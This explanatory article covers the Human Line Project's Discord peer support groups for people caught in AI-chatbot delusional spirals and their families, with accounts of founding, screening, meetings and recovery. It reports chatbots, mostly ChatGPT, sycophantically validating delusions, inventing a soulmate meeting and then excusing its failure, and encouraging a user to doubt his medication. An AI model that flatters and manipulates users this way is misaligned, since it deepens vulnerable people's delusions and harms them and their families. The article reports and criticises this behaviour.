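# The Human Line Project's Peer Support Groups for People Affected by AI Delusions

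## What the Human Line Project is and how its support groups began

The Human Line Project is a Canadian nonprofit that runs online support groups for people who developed false beliefs during long conversations with AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, and for their families and friends. Etienne Brisson, a business coach from Trois-Rivières, Quebec, started it in spring 2025, when he was 25, after a relative's breakdown. The groups meet on Discord, a platform where organisers can set up private "servers" for text chat and audio and video calls. They offer peer support, which is help from people with similar experiences rather than from clinicians. The moderators, members who screen newcomers and run the meetings, say the group does not replace professional therapy, according to NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026).

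### Delusional spirals and the dispute over their name

The group's members use "delusional spiral", or just "spiral", to mean a period of intense chatbot use in which a person's false beliefs grow as the chatbot affirms them. They call someone who has been through one a "spiraler". Most other members are "friends and family", who joined because someone close to them is or was in a spiral.

Tom Pollak, a neuropsychiatrist at King's College London, and his colleagues described a common path into a spiral in a Lancet Psychiatry paper, which is summarised in the Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), an investigation by the British newspaper The Observer. The user begins with practical questions, comes to trust the chatbot, and moves on to personal or philosophical subjects, where the chatbot constantly validates what they say. Pollak's colleague Hamilton Morrin has seen users come to believe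 that the chatbot is conscious and that they woke it, that they have made a great scientific discovery, or that the company behind the chatbot is watching them. Some fall in love with the chatbot.

The technical word for a chatbot's habit of agreeing is sycophancy. *Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on how these delusions may arise, uses the definition "the propensity of models to excessively agree with or flatter users". One hypothesis is that chatbots learn this habit in training, because developers tune them on people's ratings of their answers and people tend to like agreement. Sycophancy matters in a spiral because the user doesn't hear the objections another person would raise. If someone claims to have broken the world's encryption, a friend will probably ask how, while a sycophantic chatbot is more likely to build on the claim.

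In April 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released a GPT-4o update that made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic, then withdrew it within days. Around the same time, ChatGPT became able to draw on all of a user's past conversations. In CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*, Micky Small, now a moderator, says many members' spirals began that month and blames the memory change. The two changes came so close together that members' recollections can hardly show which one mattered. Neither explains the case that led to the project, because Brisson's relative was already in hospital in March. Chatbots also differ in how they respond to delusions. Luke Nicholls, a doctoral researcher at City University of New York, tested five in a simulated conversation that grew steadily more delusional. The Observer investigation reported in April 2026 that GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 and Gemini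 3 Pro validated the delusions, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 responded safely and became safer as the conversation went on.

The press usually calls such episodes "AI psychosis", as does Allan Brooks, the group's best-known member, but Small prefers "spirals". "AI psychosis" is not a psychiatric diagnosis. Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, use "AI-induced psychosis" only as "a working construct rather than a validated clinical entity". The commentary *AI psychosis is not a new threat* argues that a new diagnosis is probably unnecessary, because people with psychosis have worked the technology and media of their day into their delusions in every era. It acknowledges that chatbots, unlike books and films, converse with their users.

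The dispute over terms reflects a disagreement about cause. "AI-induced" implies that the chatbot caused the illness. *Delusions by design?* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) uses "AI-associated delusions", which means only that the delusions and the chatbot use occurred together. This caution suits the evidence, because a person who is becoming ill for other reasons may also start using a chatbot day and night.

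### OpenAI's estimate

Nobody has a reliable count of these episodes. Reports on the group usually take their figure from OpenAI's post *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025). OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, and 0.01% of messages, show "possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania" (Raicu reproduces the passage in *About Chatbot Psychosis*). The company was reporting 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% would be about 560,000 people.

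The estimate counts signs in conversations, not diagnoses, and doesn't show what caused them. Among 800 million people, many would have a psychotic illness or bipolar disorder even if chatbots did not exist, and anyone whose messages to ChatGPT show signs of mania can be counted, whatever its cause. The estimate also doesn't measure new cases, since the same person may show signs in more than one week. It covers only ChatGPT, although members of the group also report spirals with Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and companion apps such as Replika.

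OpenAI has also not disclosed how it defines or detects these signs, and a member of its advisory council on wellbeing told The Observer that the council does not know how the company arrived at the figure. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a case report, cautions that the automated analysis behind the figure may affect its validity. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, OpenAI calls the numbers rough and says that its risk categories overlap. The company put signs of suicidal intent and of emotional dependence at about 0.15% of weekly users each. The true number of people with signs of psychosis or mania could be higher or lower than OpenAI's estimate.

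The percentage also doesn't carry over to later years. The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*, from July 2026, applies 0.07% to a billion users to get close to 700,000. By then OpenAI had retired GPT-4o. OpenAI had also reported in the October post that retraining had cut undesirable responses in sensitive conversations by 65–80%.

Dolan (2026), in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*, reports on a study of hospital records at one large medical center, in which 61% of the cases were people in a first episode of psychosis. These records leave out everyone who never went for treatment, so they cannot be used to count all the people affected.

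### A hospital stay and a questionnaire

In March 2025 a relative of Brisson's, an uncle according to The Hustle, emailed the family to say that he had developed an AI, based on ChatGPT, that was sentient and capable of love. *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI* (Patriquin, 2025) describes what followed. Within a week the man had cut off everyone in the family except Brisson, whose help he wanted on the project. Brisson's mother called the police, who found him at home in Quebec City. He seemed not to have eaten or slept for days, and they took him to a psychiatric hospital, where he spent 21 days. He had no history of mental health problems. From the ward he kept writing to the chatbot, which replied that it would never leave him.

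Brisson looked for help for families in this position and found little. He then searched Reddit for posts about similar experiences and sent the writers questionnaires about what had happened to them or to someone they knew. According to Patriquin, the questionnaires cover whether the person lost a job or went to hospital, whether they think the AI is conscious or a real person, and how their behaviour has changed since they began talking to it. About ten people answered in the first week, and six of them described a death or a hospitalisation.

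Patriquin and NPR agree on the replies but differ on how many people Brisson had approached. Patriquin reports that he sent the questionnaires to more than 100 people, while Brisson told NPR that he messaged "probably 25 people" in the first week. Both figures may be right if the larger one covers a longer period, but neither account confirms this.

Brisson wrote only to people who had already posted publicly about AI delusions, so the six cannot give a rate of harm, whether they are divided by ten (60%), 25 (24%) or 100 (6%). People with a death or hospital stay to report also had more reason than most to reply. The replies were personal accounts rather than medical records, and neither article separates the deaths from the hospitalisations. The replies did show that other families believed they had been through the same thing, which was what struck Brisson at the time.

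### From a group chat to a Discord server

Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Ontario, was one of the Reddit users who received a questionnaire. His own spiral began in May 2025 and lasted about three weeks. He told Patriquin that Brisson was the first person he had talked to who knew exactly what he meant. The support group grew out of contacts like this one. "It started with four of us," Brooks recalls in Harrison Dupré's *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions*. Another of the four, who goes by Dex, had turned to Reddit for answers after finding that his wife was communicating with what she believed were spiritual beings inside ChatGPT.

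The Reddit chat became unwieldy as more people joined, so the group moved to Discord under the name Spiral Support Group. At first, members spent much of their time reading closely through transcripts of chatbot conversations and teaching themselves how the underlying language models work. Peer support has since become the group's main purpose.

Published accounts date the founding of the Human Line Project from March to the summer of 2025. Patriquin writes that Brisson launched it at the end of March, while Brisson's relative was still in hospital, and The Hustle also gives March. CBS News gives April, and Harrison Dupré writes "over the summer". The project and the support group may have started at different times, which would explain much of the disagreement. Brisson was documenting cases from the start of April. The group chat that included Brooks cannot have begun before his spiral ended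 in late May, and by July Harrison Dupré was reporting on a group with about two dozen active members.

### Growth in members and in collected cases

The project keeps separate running totals of members, who are the people in its support groups, and collected cases, which are reports of harm sent to the project, usually by questionnaire. A single case may bring in several members, if a whole family joins, or none. Longmore (2025), in *Delusion, paranoia, spiralling*, conflates the two by writing that the organisation had "gathered data from about 200 members".

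Bond (2026), in the January radio report *AI chatbots upended their lives. They found support from each other*, gave the membership as around 200. NPR's web version, updated in August 2026, still gives that figure, but it is almost certainly the January count, since other outlets had published much higher numbers by August.

| Date | Members of the support groups | Collected cases |
|---|---|---|
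| July 2025 | about two dozen active (Harrison Dupré) | |
| November 2025 | nearly 200 (Harrison Dupré) | more than 240 (Patriquin); nearly 250 (Harrison Dupré) |
| January 2026 | around 200 (Bond) | |
| April 2026 | | 376 (Pulitzer Center) |
| Mid-2026 | over 300 (CBS News) | more than 400 (CBS News) |
| July 2026 | about 400 (The Hustle) | |

Membership rose roughly eightfold between July and November 2025. In those months The New York Times and CNN told Brooks's story, and some spiralers recognised their own experience in it and got in touch. Membership stayed flat over the winter, then about doubled by the following July. Members include a handful of mental health professionals and AI researchers. Far fewer people take part in any one week, and The Hustle reports that about 20 attend meetings.

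Cases have come in more evenly. The first 240 took almost eight months, or about 30 a month, and the next 130 or so came at nearly the same pace. The mid-2026 figure is less strictly defined than the earlier ones, since CBS News describes it as the number of people with similar stories Brisson has heard from. These counts don't measure how often spirals happen. Staff and volunteers search Reddit and other forums for stories, so the total depends on how hard they look as well as on how many people are harmed.

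### Staff, other work and money

By November 2025 the project had about 15 employees and volunteers. Brisson, who had dropped out of university and made his living from house painting, house flipping and business coaching, acknowledges that he has no clinical training. His vice-president, Benjamin Dorey, then 22, is a former business mentee. Brooks, who oversees the moderators, became the first employee in September 2025 according to Patriquin, or in October according to The Hustle.

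Besides offering support, the project has briefed lawmakers in Canada and the United States, and it helps academics find people willing to share their experiences. Patriquin names Zeynep Tüfekçi at Princeton and Jared Moore at Stanford as research partners. Some of the conversations in the Stanford study *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) came through the project.

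The project also refers people to lawyers. In March 2025, Brisson first wrote to Meetali Jain, director of the Tech Justice Law Project in Washington. That November, her organisation and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in California, four of them involving suicide. One of the plaintiffs is Brooks, whom the Human Line Project had referred. OpenAI has called the cases "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" and says it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world help. Brisson told Longmore that litigation is "probably the only way to get change", because he does not expect the companies to regulate themselves. The project therefore has an interest in showing that chatbots do harm, which is a reason to treat its case totals as an advocate's record, but not to doubt the individuals who wrote in.

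The founders have funded the project. Brisson and Dorey had put in $65,000 of their savings by November 2025 and expected to spend another $350,000 on expansion over the following year. In July 2026, when the project was still self-funded, Brisson told The Hustle that the proceeds of his earlier businesses could keep it going for another year and a half, after which he would need another source of revenue.

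## How the groups admit members, run meetings and refer people to other help

### First contact and screening

Many newcomers find the group through news stories about its members. Chad Nicholls, a 49-year-old software engineer, saw Brooks on CNN and was struck by how similar ChatGPT's claims to both men had been. Harrison Dupré reports that Nicholls wrote to Brooks, who added him to the Discord server. James, who goes by his middle name and is now a moderator, got in touch after reading about Brooks in The New York Times. Others first hear from the project when it sends them a questionnaire. Brooks says that for every email like Nicholls's, he gets another from someone still in a spiral who insists that Brooks was never delusional and had been onto something.

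The group used to be easier to enter. Several people still in crisis joined, posted long, often chatbot-written messages about their delusions, and argued with members who doubted them. The Hustle instead attributes the screening to trolling by "AI acolytes or defenders" in early versions of the group. Both accounts may be true, and they may overlap, because a person who argues at length that their chatbot is alive can look like a troll to everyone else. Moderators have good reason to distinguish people in crisis from trolls, and a live conversation makes that easier than a written form, which an applicant could have a chatbot fill in.

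Moderators now meet each applicant on a video call before letting them into the server. Published accounts don't describe what they ask, how they decide, or what happens to the people they turn away, who may be the ones in most trouble. Brooks says the group is meant both to be a safety net for people dealing with the aftermath of a spiral and to break people out of one. But he and Brisson both say they have had the most success with people who had already begun to doubt their delusions. Screening probably increases the share of such people in the group, some of whom would have recovered anyway. The group's success stories are therefore weak evidence of how well it would help someone who has no doubts.

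After the call, the newcomer writes an introduction for the other members, saying who they are and why they came. The moderators have found that this step quickly shows people that many others have similar stories. Some newcomers spend their first days reading other people's introductions without posting, or join a call with their camera and microphone off. Seeing the similarities between stories can weaken a delusion. Someone who believes that a chatbot chose them alone for a mission may find this harder to believe after reading the same story from a dozen strangers.

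### Separate and shared spaces

Most of the server's text channels are open to everyone, but spiralers have some channels and a weekly video call of their own, as do friends and family members. A larger weekly call is open to both groups. The Hustle reports four meetings a week. The fourth may be an art session, since Harrison Dupré writes that a handful of members meet every week to make art. Between meetings, people post photos of their pets and meals, share music and remind each other to go outside.

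Members are online around the clock. According to The Hustle, this deliberately mimics how people use chatbots and is meant to prevent relapse. A chatbot answers at any hour, so someone who feels lonely at night and has nobody else to write to is likely to go back to it.

The moderators separated spiralers from friends and family because the two groups need different things. Spiralers early in recovery often want to go through their delusions in detail, including the "work" the chatbot gave them and what its invented terms meant. This can be very hard on friends and family, many of whom are still dealing with a relative's delusions at home. Dex, a moderator who joined because of his wife's spiral, says the family channel shields its members from people who may still partly believe in their delusions. He says such contact can be traumatising for someone whose relative has disappeared or is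 in jail. He told NPR that the hardest case is someone who has recently left a spiral but still speaks of their chatbot with reverence.

The moderators kept the shared call because they think each side can learn from the other. Spiralers can explain what a spiral feels like, and they can see in the grief of friends and family how such episodes hurt other people.

These arrangements protect families from spiralers better than they protect spiralers from each other. People who have only just stopped believing in their delusions could persuade one another to believe again, especially if they shared a belief, such as that their chatbots were conscious. No published account reports that this has happened in the group, but Brooks has seen people whose delusions no longer depend on a chatbot because they "see their delusion in everything". Preventing relapses in meetings therefore depends a good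 deal on the moderators present. *Digital altruism*, a study of moderators of online mental health communities, cites evidence that unmoderated communities can suffer from distorted information and bad-tempered exchanges.

### When someone goes back to the chatbot

Some people join while they are, in Brooks's words, "half in it", then go back into the spiral and leave. He says the whole moderation team then follows up to make sure the person knows they can return. Some come back within three days, and others take a week or ten days.

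Brooks says that people "oftentimes" come back, but he gives no numbers. The moderators know least about those who never return, who may have recovered on their own, gone to a doctor or become more delusional. Published accounts don't cover what the team does if a person stops answering and seems to be in danger.

### How many people attend

In July 2026 The Hustle reported about 400 members, four meetings a week and "about 20 attendees each week". It is unclear whether 20 is the total for the week or the attendance at each meeting.

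If 20 different people attend over the week, that is 5% of the 400 members, and the average meeting has as few as five people. If 20 attend each of the four meetings, the weekly total is at most 80 people, or 20% of members, and it is lower if anyone goes to more than one. In that case the total would still be at least about 40 people, or 10%, provided that the separate calls for spiralers and for friends and family were still running in July and hardly anyone attended both.

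Any of these figures would understate how many people use the group, because they leave out text chat, private messages and people who read without posting. The 400 may also include members who stopped visiting because they recovered or lost interest. A weekly count of people who read or post would be more informative, but the project does not appear to have published one.

### The moderators

The moderators have been through a spiral or watched someone close to them go through one. Brooks, James and Small spiraled themselves, while Dex joined as the husband of someone who did. The project pays Brooks, who oversees the other moderators, talks to new members and runs support meetings. Most of the other moderators are probably volunteers, but Patriquin's count of about 15 "employees and volunteers" does not separate the two or show how many moderate.

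Their help sometimes goes beyond running calls. In August 2025 a retired woman flew to her son's home after learning that he was having grandiose delusions. He was using methamphetamine and talking constantly to ChatGPT. On some nights she sat at the top of the stairs while he screamed and threw things in the basement. Dex, who had contacted her when she first joined, texted with her on one of those nights, and she also texted suicide hotlines. She told Harrison Dupré that Dex had helped her a lot. Dex had no reported clinical training and his own marriage was ending, so supporting her was a heavy responsibility.

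Small is the only moderator whose relevant training reporters mention. She used to be a counsellor on 988, the American suicide and crisis line, according to Michigan Public's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026). She likes to tell members that "what you experienced was real", and explains that she means their emotions, even when the events never happened. She needs to explain this because a newcomer who still half believes the delusion could take the quoted words as confirmation.

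No published account mentions a clinician who supervises the moderators, although a few mental health professionals belong to the group. According to *Digital altruism*, volunteer moderators in online communities often get only basic training and do not have to take part in clinical supervision. Togetherall, an online mental health community, reports in *Trained Peers* that its peer supporters take a ten-week course supervised by its clinical team. Mental health professionals called Wall Guides moderate the community. In the Human Line groups, the same few people offer support, decide who gets in and moderate.

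That is a lot to ask of people who are recovering themselves. Brooks told Longmore that he finds it traumatic to look at his old ChatGPT conversation, and that a therapist has seen symptoms in him consistent with post-traumatic stress disorder, though he has no formal diagnosis. He encounters similar stories every week in his work for the project.

Small has also written a free five-day email course for relatives, which is her own and not the project's. She advertises it on her page *Supporting Someone in an AI Spiral*. It covers how to tell whether someone's chatbot use is a problem, why shaming them or telling them to "just stop" backfires, and when to look for professional help. One lesson consists of scripts for difficult conversations. The page's only evidence that the course works is a one-line testimonial from an unnamed Discord member.

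### The LEAP method

Members who support others use LEAP (listen, empathize, agree, partner), a way of talking with someone who does not accept that they are ill. The American psychologist Xavier Amador developed it for the families and clinicians of people with serious mental illness. A guide on the technology site Gadget Review correctly gives the first step as "listen", but The Hustle gives it as "learn".

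In an invented example of these steps, a man tells his sister that he and a chatbot have designed an engine that needs no fuel, and that he is about to quit his job to build it. She first listens until he finishes, then repeats what she heard: "You've worked on this every night for two months, and you're afraid someone will steal it." Next she empathizes with his feelings without discussing the engine: "That sounds exciting, and exhausting too." Then she looks for something they agree on: "We both want you to be able to pay the rent if this takes longer than you expect." Finally, she proposes a step they can take as partners: "Could we show the drawings to an engineer before you hand in your notice?"

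"Agree" is the easiest step to get wrong. If the sister praised the engine, she would be doing what the chatbot did, but if she told him flatly that it could not work, he might go back to the chatbot for a second opinion. The Gadget Review guide also advises against opening with "That's not real."

The method suits some delusions better than others. Brooks sorts those he sees in the group into three kinds: scientific or mathematical, spiritual, and persecutory, in which the chatbot takes the user's side in a personal conflict. Spiritual beliefs can't be tested the way an engineer can test an engine, and Brooks asks of them, "How can you tell someone that they're wrong?" In these cases the shared step probably has to concern something else, such as sleep or money. In a persecutory spiral, the chatbot may have cast the relative who is trying to help as the enemy, so even the first step is difficult.

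Published accounts don't describe how members learn LEAP or how closely they follow it. Screening tends to keep out people who are still fully convinced of their delusions, so LEAP may be most useful to friends and family, who can try it at home with someone who would never join the group.

### The comparison with Alcoholics Anonymous

The Hustle calls the meetings "not unlike AA". In both, people with the same problem meet regularly without a therapist in charge, newcomers can just listen, and those who relapse are welcome back. The Discord server also has a separate channel and call for friends and family, much as families of drinkers have their own fellowship, Al-Anon.

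The Human Line groups admit members very differently from AA, which requires only a desire to stop drinking and doesn't interview newcomers. That rule would not work well for spirals, because a person in the middle of one often sees nothing to stop. No published account describes an equivalent of AA's twelve steps in the Human Line groups, and they do not seem to require abstinence from AI. Brooks has largely given up AI, while Small still uses chatbots and finds them helpful.

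The two organisations also deal with the public in nearly opposite ways. AA takes no position on public issues and asks its members to stay anonymous in the press. The Human Line Project campaigns for regulation, and press coverage of named members is one of the main ways new people find it. Comparing the project with AA is therefore fair for its meetings but misleading for the organisation as a whole.

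AA groups also commonly meet in a room that anyone can walk into, whereas the Human Line groups require a Discord account. AI Recovery Collective's *Tech Veteran Launches First Survivor-Led Organization for AI Chatbot Psychological Harm* (2025) argues that unfamiliar platforms and new apps are a barrier, particularly for people already hurt by technology. Paul Hebert, the organisation's founder, says that families shouldn't have to "download and learn new platforms" to get help. His press release names neither Discord nor the Human Line Project, and promotes a web-based community that he was preparing to launch. Discord also runs in a web browser, so newcomers can avoid the download, but they must still open an account and learn to use a server with many channels. The screening call may be a bigger obstacle for some. A person who came to believe during their spiral that a technology company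 was watching them may not want to appear on video before a stranger.

### Referrals to clinicians, lawyers, journalists and researchers

Patriquin describes the project as partly a triage centre that connects people with counselling services, lawyers, the media and academics. Longmore says it also connects them with mental health professionals. Neither names a clinic or explains how the project chooses whom to recommend. The project does not appear to have published an emergency procedure or any referral figures, and without those figures outsiders cannot tell how many members reach a clinician through the group. Brooks and Small both have therapists, but neither is reported to have found one through the group.

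This is a serious gap because peers can't handle some situations. The man in the basement was using methamphetamine, which can cause psychosis by itself. He needed a medical assessment, which a support group cannot provide.

The legal referrals are easier to trace because lawsuits are public. Patriquin implies that the project referred people besides Brooks to Jain, but doesn't name them. Moderators have also invited journalists and researchers to connect with members who wanted to share their stories, according to NPR.

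### Support and recruitment in one organisation

The project's work supporting distressed people may conflict with its search for plaintiffs, witnesses and study participants. Brisson told The Hustle that his first reaction to his uncle's breakdown was that "this is the next mass tort", meaning many people suing over the same harm. Brooks is in an especially awkward position because he oversees the moderators while suing OpenAI. A newcomer who owes their recovery partly to him may find it hard to refuse when the project asks for their story, even if he never presses them. People who have just come out of a delusion may also agree to things they would turn down a few months later, such as an interview under their own name, which is hard to take back.

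A lawsuit can also affect how someone understands what happened to them. A plaintiff has to argue that the chatbot caused the harm, but to recover, they may need to look more closely at other causes, such as drug use, lack of sleep or an illness that was already developing. A plaintiff's messages in a support channel could also become evidence if the defendant's lawyers ask the court for them.

Brisson combines the two kinds of work partly because the people asking him for help were in the best position to supply evidence of harm from chatbots. The policymakers, lawyers and academics he approached in 2025 knew that chatbots were causing or worsening mental health problems but had little research to go on, and he expected regulation to take decades. He also hopes to prevent further spirals by forcing companies to change their products, which support groups alone cannot do. Publicity has helped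 individuals too. Nicholls and James both recognised their own spirals in Brooks's story. Some members may also find it a relief to do something useful with a humiliating experience.

No published account describes a member who felt pressured to sue or speak to a reporter, and none mentions lawyers paying the project for referrals. But reporters mostly meet members who are willing to talk, so they could easily have missed anyone who felt pressured. The project does not appear to have published rules about this. The risk would be lower with a waiting period before anyone raises lawsuits or interviews with a new member, a written promise that support never depends on taking part, and a contact for such requests who is not a moderator.

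The Hustle reports that OpenAI and Google helped fund the Stanford study of delusional spirals. Members who share their transcripts with researchers need to know about such funding, because those who blame either company may object to it. The Stanford researchers also recruit without the project's help through their site, SPIRALS, where anyone who has had a harmful experience with a chatbot can describe it and choose whether to include their transcripts.

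## How members and families describe recovery

Most of the spiralers who have told reporters about their recovery seem to have stopped believing their delusions before they joined the group. They credit the group mainly with helping them afterwards, when they were ashamed, lonely and out of practice at talking to people. Friends and family members give different accounts, because many are still waiting for a relative to recover.

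### How the belief broke

For almost three weeks, until 24 May 2025, Brooks believed that he and ChatGPT had invented a kind of mathematics that could break encryption and decode messages from space. He wrote to security agencies and dozens of researchers about it, and began to doubt it when almost nobody answered. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) describes how he then went back to Google's Gemini, which had earlier told him that he would be a modern-day Einstein if the theory worked. He realised that his earlier questions had been leading, so he opened a new chat and asked about a hypothetical discovery. Gemini put the chance that it was real at close to zero. He copied the two chatbots' answers back and forth for half an hour, until ChatGPT conceded that none of it was true.

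A second chatbot is an unreliable check on the first, since Gemini's answers flattered or corrected Brooks depending on how he asked. His family had not changed his mind either. When his older brother told him to snap out of it, Brooks repeated the remark to ChatGPT, which gave a long explanation of why he was not having delusions of grandeur.

Small's spiral ended on the same day, in a Los Angeles bookstore. ChatGPT had told her that her soulmate would meet her there at 3:14 p.m., but nobody came. An earlier meeting had also failed, on 27 April, when she waited at a beach until after sunset, then sat in her car and cried. ChatGPT apologised for misleading her, but soon went back to speaking as Solara, the persona she knew, and told her that her soulmate wasn't ready. She kept believing for four more weeks. After the bookstore, according to Michigan Public, she read back through her conversations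 to find out how they had reached this point.

Other members describe a moment when events contradicted the chatbot. Adam Thomas, a 36-year-old from Oregon, followed what felt like an inner compass, with ChatGPT's encouragement, until he was living in a van in the desert. One night he locked his keys inside it and had to sleep on a stranger's futon. He told Longmore he wondered why a real mission would have dragged him "into nothing". Joe Alary of Toronto spent five months and more than $25,000 on an AI companion that he thought was leading him to a grand theory of physics. A stay in a psychiatric ward did not change his mind, and he refused mood stabilisers after the chatbot encouraged his doubts about them. He then hired programmers, who found only meaningless code in his files.

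All of these beliefs led people to expect something that didn't happen. The first failure often didn't end the belief, because the chatbot could supply an excuse for it, as it did for Small at the beach.

James and Nicholls came out of their spirals another way, by recognising themselves in someone else's story. James believed that ChatGPT was conscious and had spent about $900 on a computer to free it from OpenAI. He had told his wife that he was building something like Amazon's Alexa, and his friends knew only that he was excited about an AI project. They couldn't talk him out of the belief because they didn't know about it. He was still convinced when he began reading about Brooks in The New York Times. Gold reports in *They thought they were making technological breakthroughs. It was an AI-sparked delusion* that by the end of the article James had decided to speak to a professional. He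 also sent the article to some friends, who texted back one by one to say how sorry they were.

By the time Nicholls saw Brooks on television, he had spent six months on a chatbot meant to help people process trauma, and it had failed whenever he tested it. ChatGPT kept assuring him that the project was real. He told CBS News that he could not see why an AI would lie to him, and he found an explanation in Brooks's story.

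The group can claim some credit for these two recoveries, since Brooks was one of its founders and had gone public to warn others. But a newspaper article changed James's mind, and he contacted the group afterwards. Moderators and members told Harrison Dupré that the community has also pulled several people back from the edge of a breakdown. That may well be true, although none of the spiralers profiled by reporters describes losing a belief during a meeting.

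### Shame and the relief of a shared pattern

When people stop believing a delusion, they have to face what they did while they believed it. Brooks had warned the police and the National Security Agency about a threat that did not exist and listed himself on LinkedIn as an independent cryptography researcher. He told NPR that finding out the truth was the most traumatic thing in his life, and that he felt shame and embarrassment and had suicidal thoughts. He has also described how far he fell, from believing he was a genius who would save the world to learning that a chatbot had led him on.

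Members say this shame eases when they learn how similar their stories are. Someone who thinks only a fool could have believed such things meets a software engineer and a former crisis counsellor who believed them too. Brisson says newcomers see that the other members are neither crazy nor dumb, and conclude the same about themselves. Small wants people to be able to talk in the group without feeling crazy. Brooks, who found the first of these people on Reddit, told Gold that connecting with them was "what saved me".

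Seeing the pattern can also be upsetting. Thomas, who was new to the group in December 2025, said it frightened him to watch other people do what he had been doing six months earlier.

Some members compare getting out of a spiral to leaving a cult, and Brisson compares a spiral to an abusive relationship, in which people find it hard to admit that someone has manipulated them. Both comparisons put the blame on the chatbot or the company behind it, which probably helps with shame. Small's explanation gives her a larger part in what happened. She concluded that the chatbot was reflecting what she wanted to hear and adding to it, so she had been, in her words, "engaging with myself". She is working with her therapist to understand how it came to take up so much of her life.

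### Company and friction

A spiral can fill most of a person's waking hours. Small spent upwards of ten hours a day with ChatGPT, and Nicholls talked to it from 6 a.m. until 2 a.m., partly through a headset he kept on. Stopping leaves a lot of empty time and ends something many people enjoyed. Small felt she had a purpose and a companion. James told NPR that he "got dopamine from every prompt" while he thought he was talking to a digital god.

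The group sees contact with other people as the way to recover. Brooks says that if spirals were a disease, "the cure is human connection", and that he has never valued other people more.

James says people offer friction that the chatbot didn't, by which he means pushback, disagreement and having to wait for an answer. He found this hard at first, because after months with ChatGPT he had to get used to humans again, who, as he told Bond, have emotions and "don't reply to you immediately".

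His explanation is plausible, because constant agreement feeds a spiral. Nicholls makes the same complaint about ChatGPT and also uses the word "friction". The two men may have arrived at the word separately, or members may have picked it up from each other. A shared vocabulary makes a strange experience easier to talk about, but it also means that members' similar accounts are not fully independent. It is also hard to tell how much friction the group provides, because members spend a good deal of time reassuring each other, and James's one concrete example of useful friction comes from listening to families.

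For some members, helping others has filled part of the gap. Small, Nicholls and James all became moderators. Nicholls hopes to correct the idea that only people looking for role play or companionship are at risk, since he was looking for neither. Brooks went furthest. Milton calls the group Brooks's "new fixation" and reports that he had trouble concentrating on his recruiting job, which he had kept throughout his spiral, and resigned at the end of 2025. Strangers were sending him frantic messages, and he felt as if he were rescuing people from a burning building and could not walk away. His new work is real, and other people confirm that it helps them, but it is also another urgent mission for someone who had just come out of one, and he may find it hard to rest from it.

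### How a call with Brisson reached Jim's mental-health worker

Jim, a 51-year-old sign-maker who lives near Bristol, England, came to believe in spring 2025 that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, was alive. He stopped sleeping, talked manically and thought he was dying of a brain haemorrhage. His family took him to doctors and emergency departments, which sent him home each time. In April he damaged a neighbour's property to force someone to assess him, and the authorities detained him in a psychiatric facility under the Mental Health Act.

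Jim suspected the chatbot but could not make himself understood. His relatives encouraged him to use his laptop because nothing else kept him still. His doctors did not see the connection either and let him keep his devices, so he went on messaging Grok from the hospital.

Some months later, after the crisis was over, Jim found an article about Brisson, and the two men spoke. According to the Pulitzer Center, Jim had spent weeks wondering whether the episode was a freak result of his troubled past. Brisson told him he knew of hundreds of similar cases. Jim raised this with the mental-health worker supporting his recovery, who confirmed that his experience was consistent with a growing number of cases linked to chatbots.

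Jim's delusion had already passed by the time of the call, but talking to peers was a turning point in how he understood his illness. It also gave him something specific to raise with a professional, and a clinician who knows about the chatbot can ask about it if the symptoms return.

Jim's doctors now believe that his long chatbot use caused the episode, and he had never been psychotic or manic before. The worker's confirmation does not prove that Grok was the cause, however. Jim also had diagnoses of post-traumatic stress disorder and ADHD, and had used cannabis and, briefly, heroin when he was younger. According to the investigation, his family and friends helped him recover.

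### What families get from the group

Dex joined hoping to reconnect with his wife. She had begun to speak and write in what seemed to be a foreign language, and he did not know why until he found her conversations with ChatGPT. They had been together for more than a decade and have two young children. In November 2025 he was still looking for something that would "pierce" her belief. By January he had given up hope, and they were divorcing. He now helps other people in the same position, and calls this a kind of wish fulfilment because he had nobody to help him.

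Marie's mother, a spiritual seeker, has developed a close relationship with a chatbot. Marie, who goes by her middle name, uses the group for information and as an outlet. She doesn't have to wonder whether the group is tired of hearing about the subject, as she does before raising it with a friend or her husband.

The retired woman who sat at the top of the stairs during her son's crisis could do little except stay and talk to him. He did not want her near him, but he wanted to know that she was there. Dex's texts gave her the company she needed. She describes those weeks as some of the hardest of her life.

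None of the three says that the group changed the relative they were worried about. Dex's marriage ended, Marie's mother was still attached to her chatbot when NPR reported on her, and Harrison Dupré does not report how the son fared. They describe relief for themselves, which is valuable because a spiral can go on for months and relatives often have no control over it.

Milton writes that many of the women in the group are there because of a man in their life. One is a 30-year-old from Kitchener, Ontario, whose husband came to believe that God had chosen him as a visionary physicist and then left her. As the cases of Dex and Marie show, men also come because of a woman in their life, and some members come because of a parent or child.

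### What spiralers and families hear from each other

Dex says that spiralers talk about feeling important and "intimately heard". Hearing this helps relatives understand behaviour that had seemed inexplicable, but it also hurts, because he asks himself whether his wife's need for this means that he wasn't giving it to her. Harrison Dupré quotes him as saying that the contact is "complex and ultimately good".

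His question has no clear answer, and it rests on an unfair comparison between him and the chatbot. A husband with a job and two small children can't be attentive at every hour, and he will sometimes disagree. A spouse who hears how good a spiral felt may need someone to point this out, and other relatives are well placed to do so.

James says that listening to families gives a spiraler the chance to think "that's where it goes" if they don't stop. His chatbot could not show him this, because it had only his account of his marriage and had praised his cover story to his wife as a smart choice. These conversations can easily go wrong. Dex has found that reverence for a chatbot upsets families, and a newcomer who is already ashamed may hear a stranger's grief as an accusation.

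### Incomplete recovery

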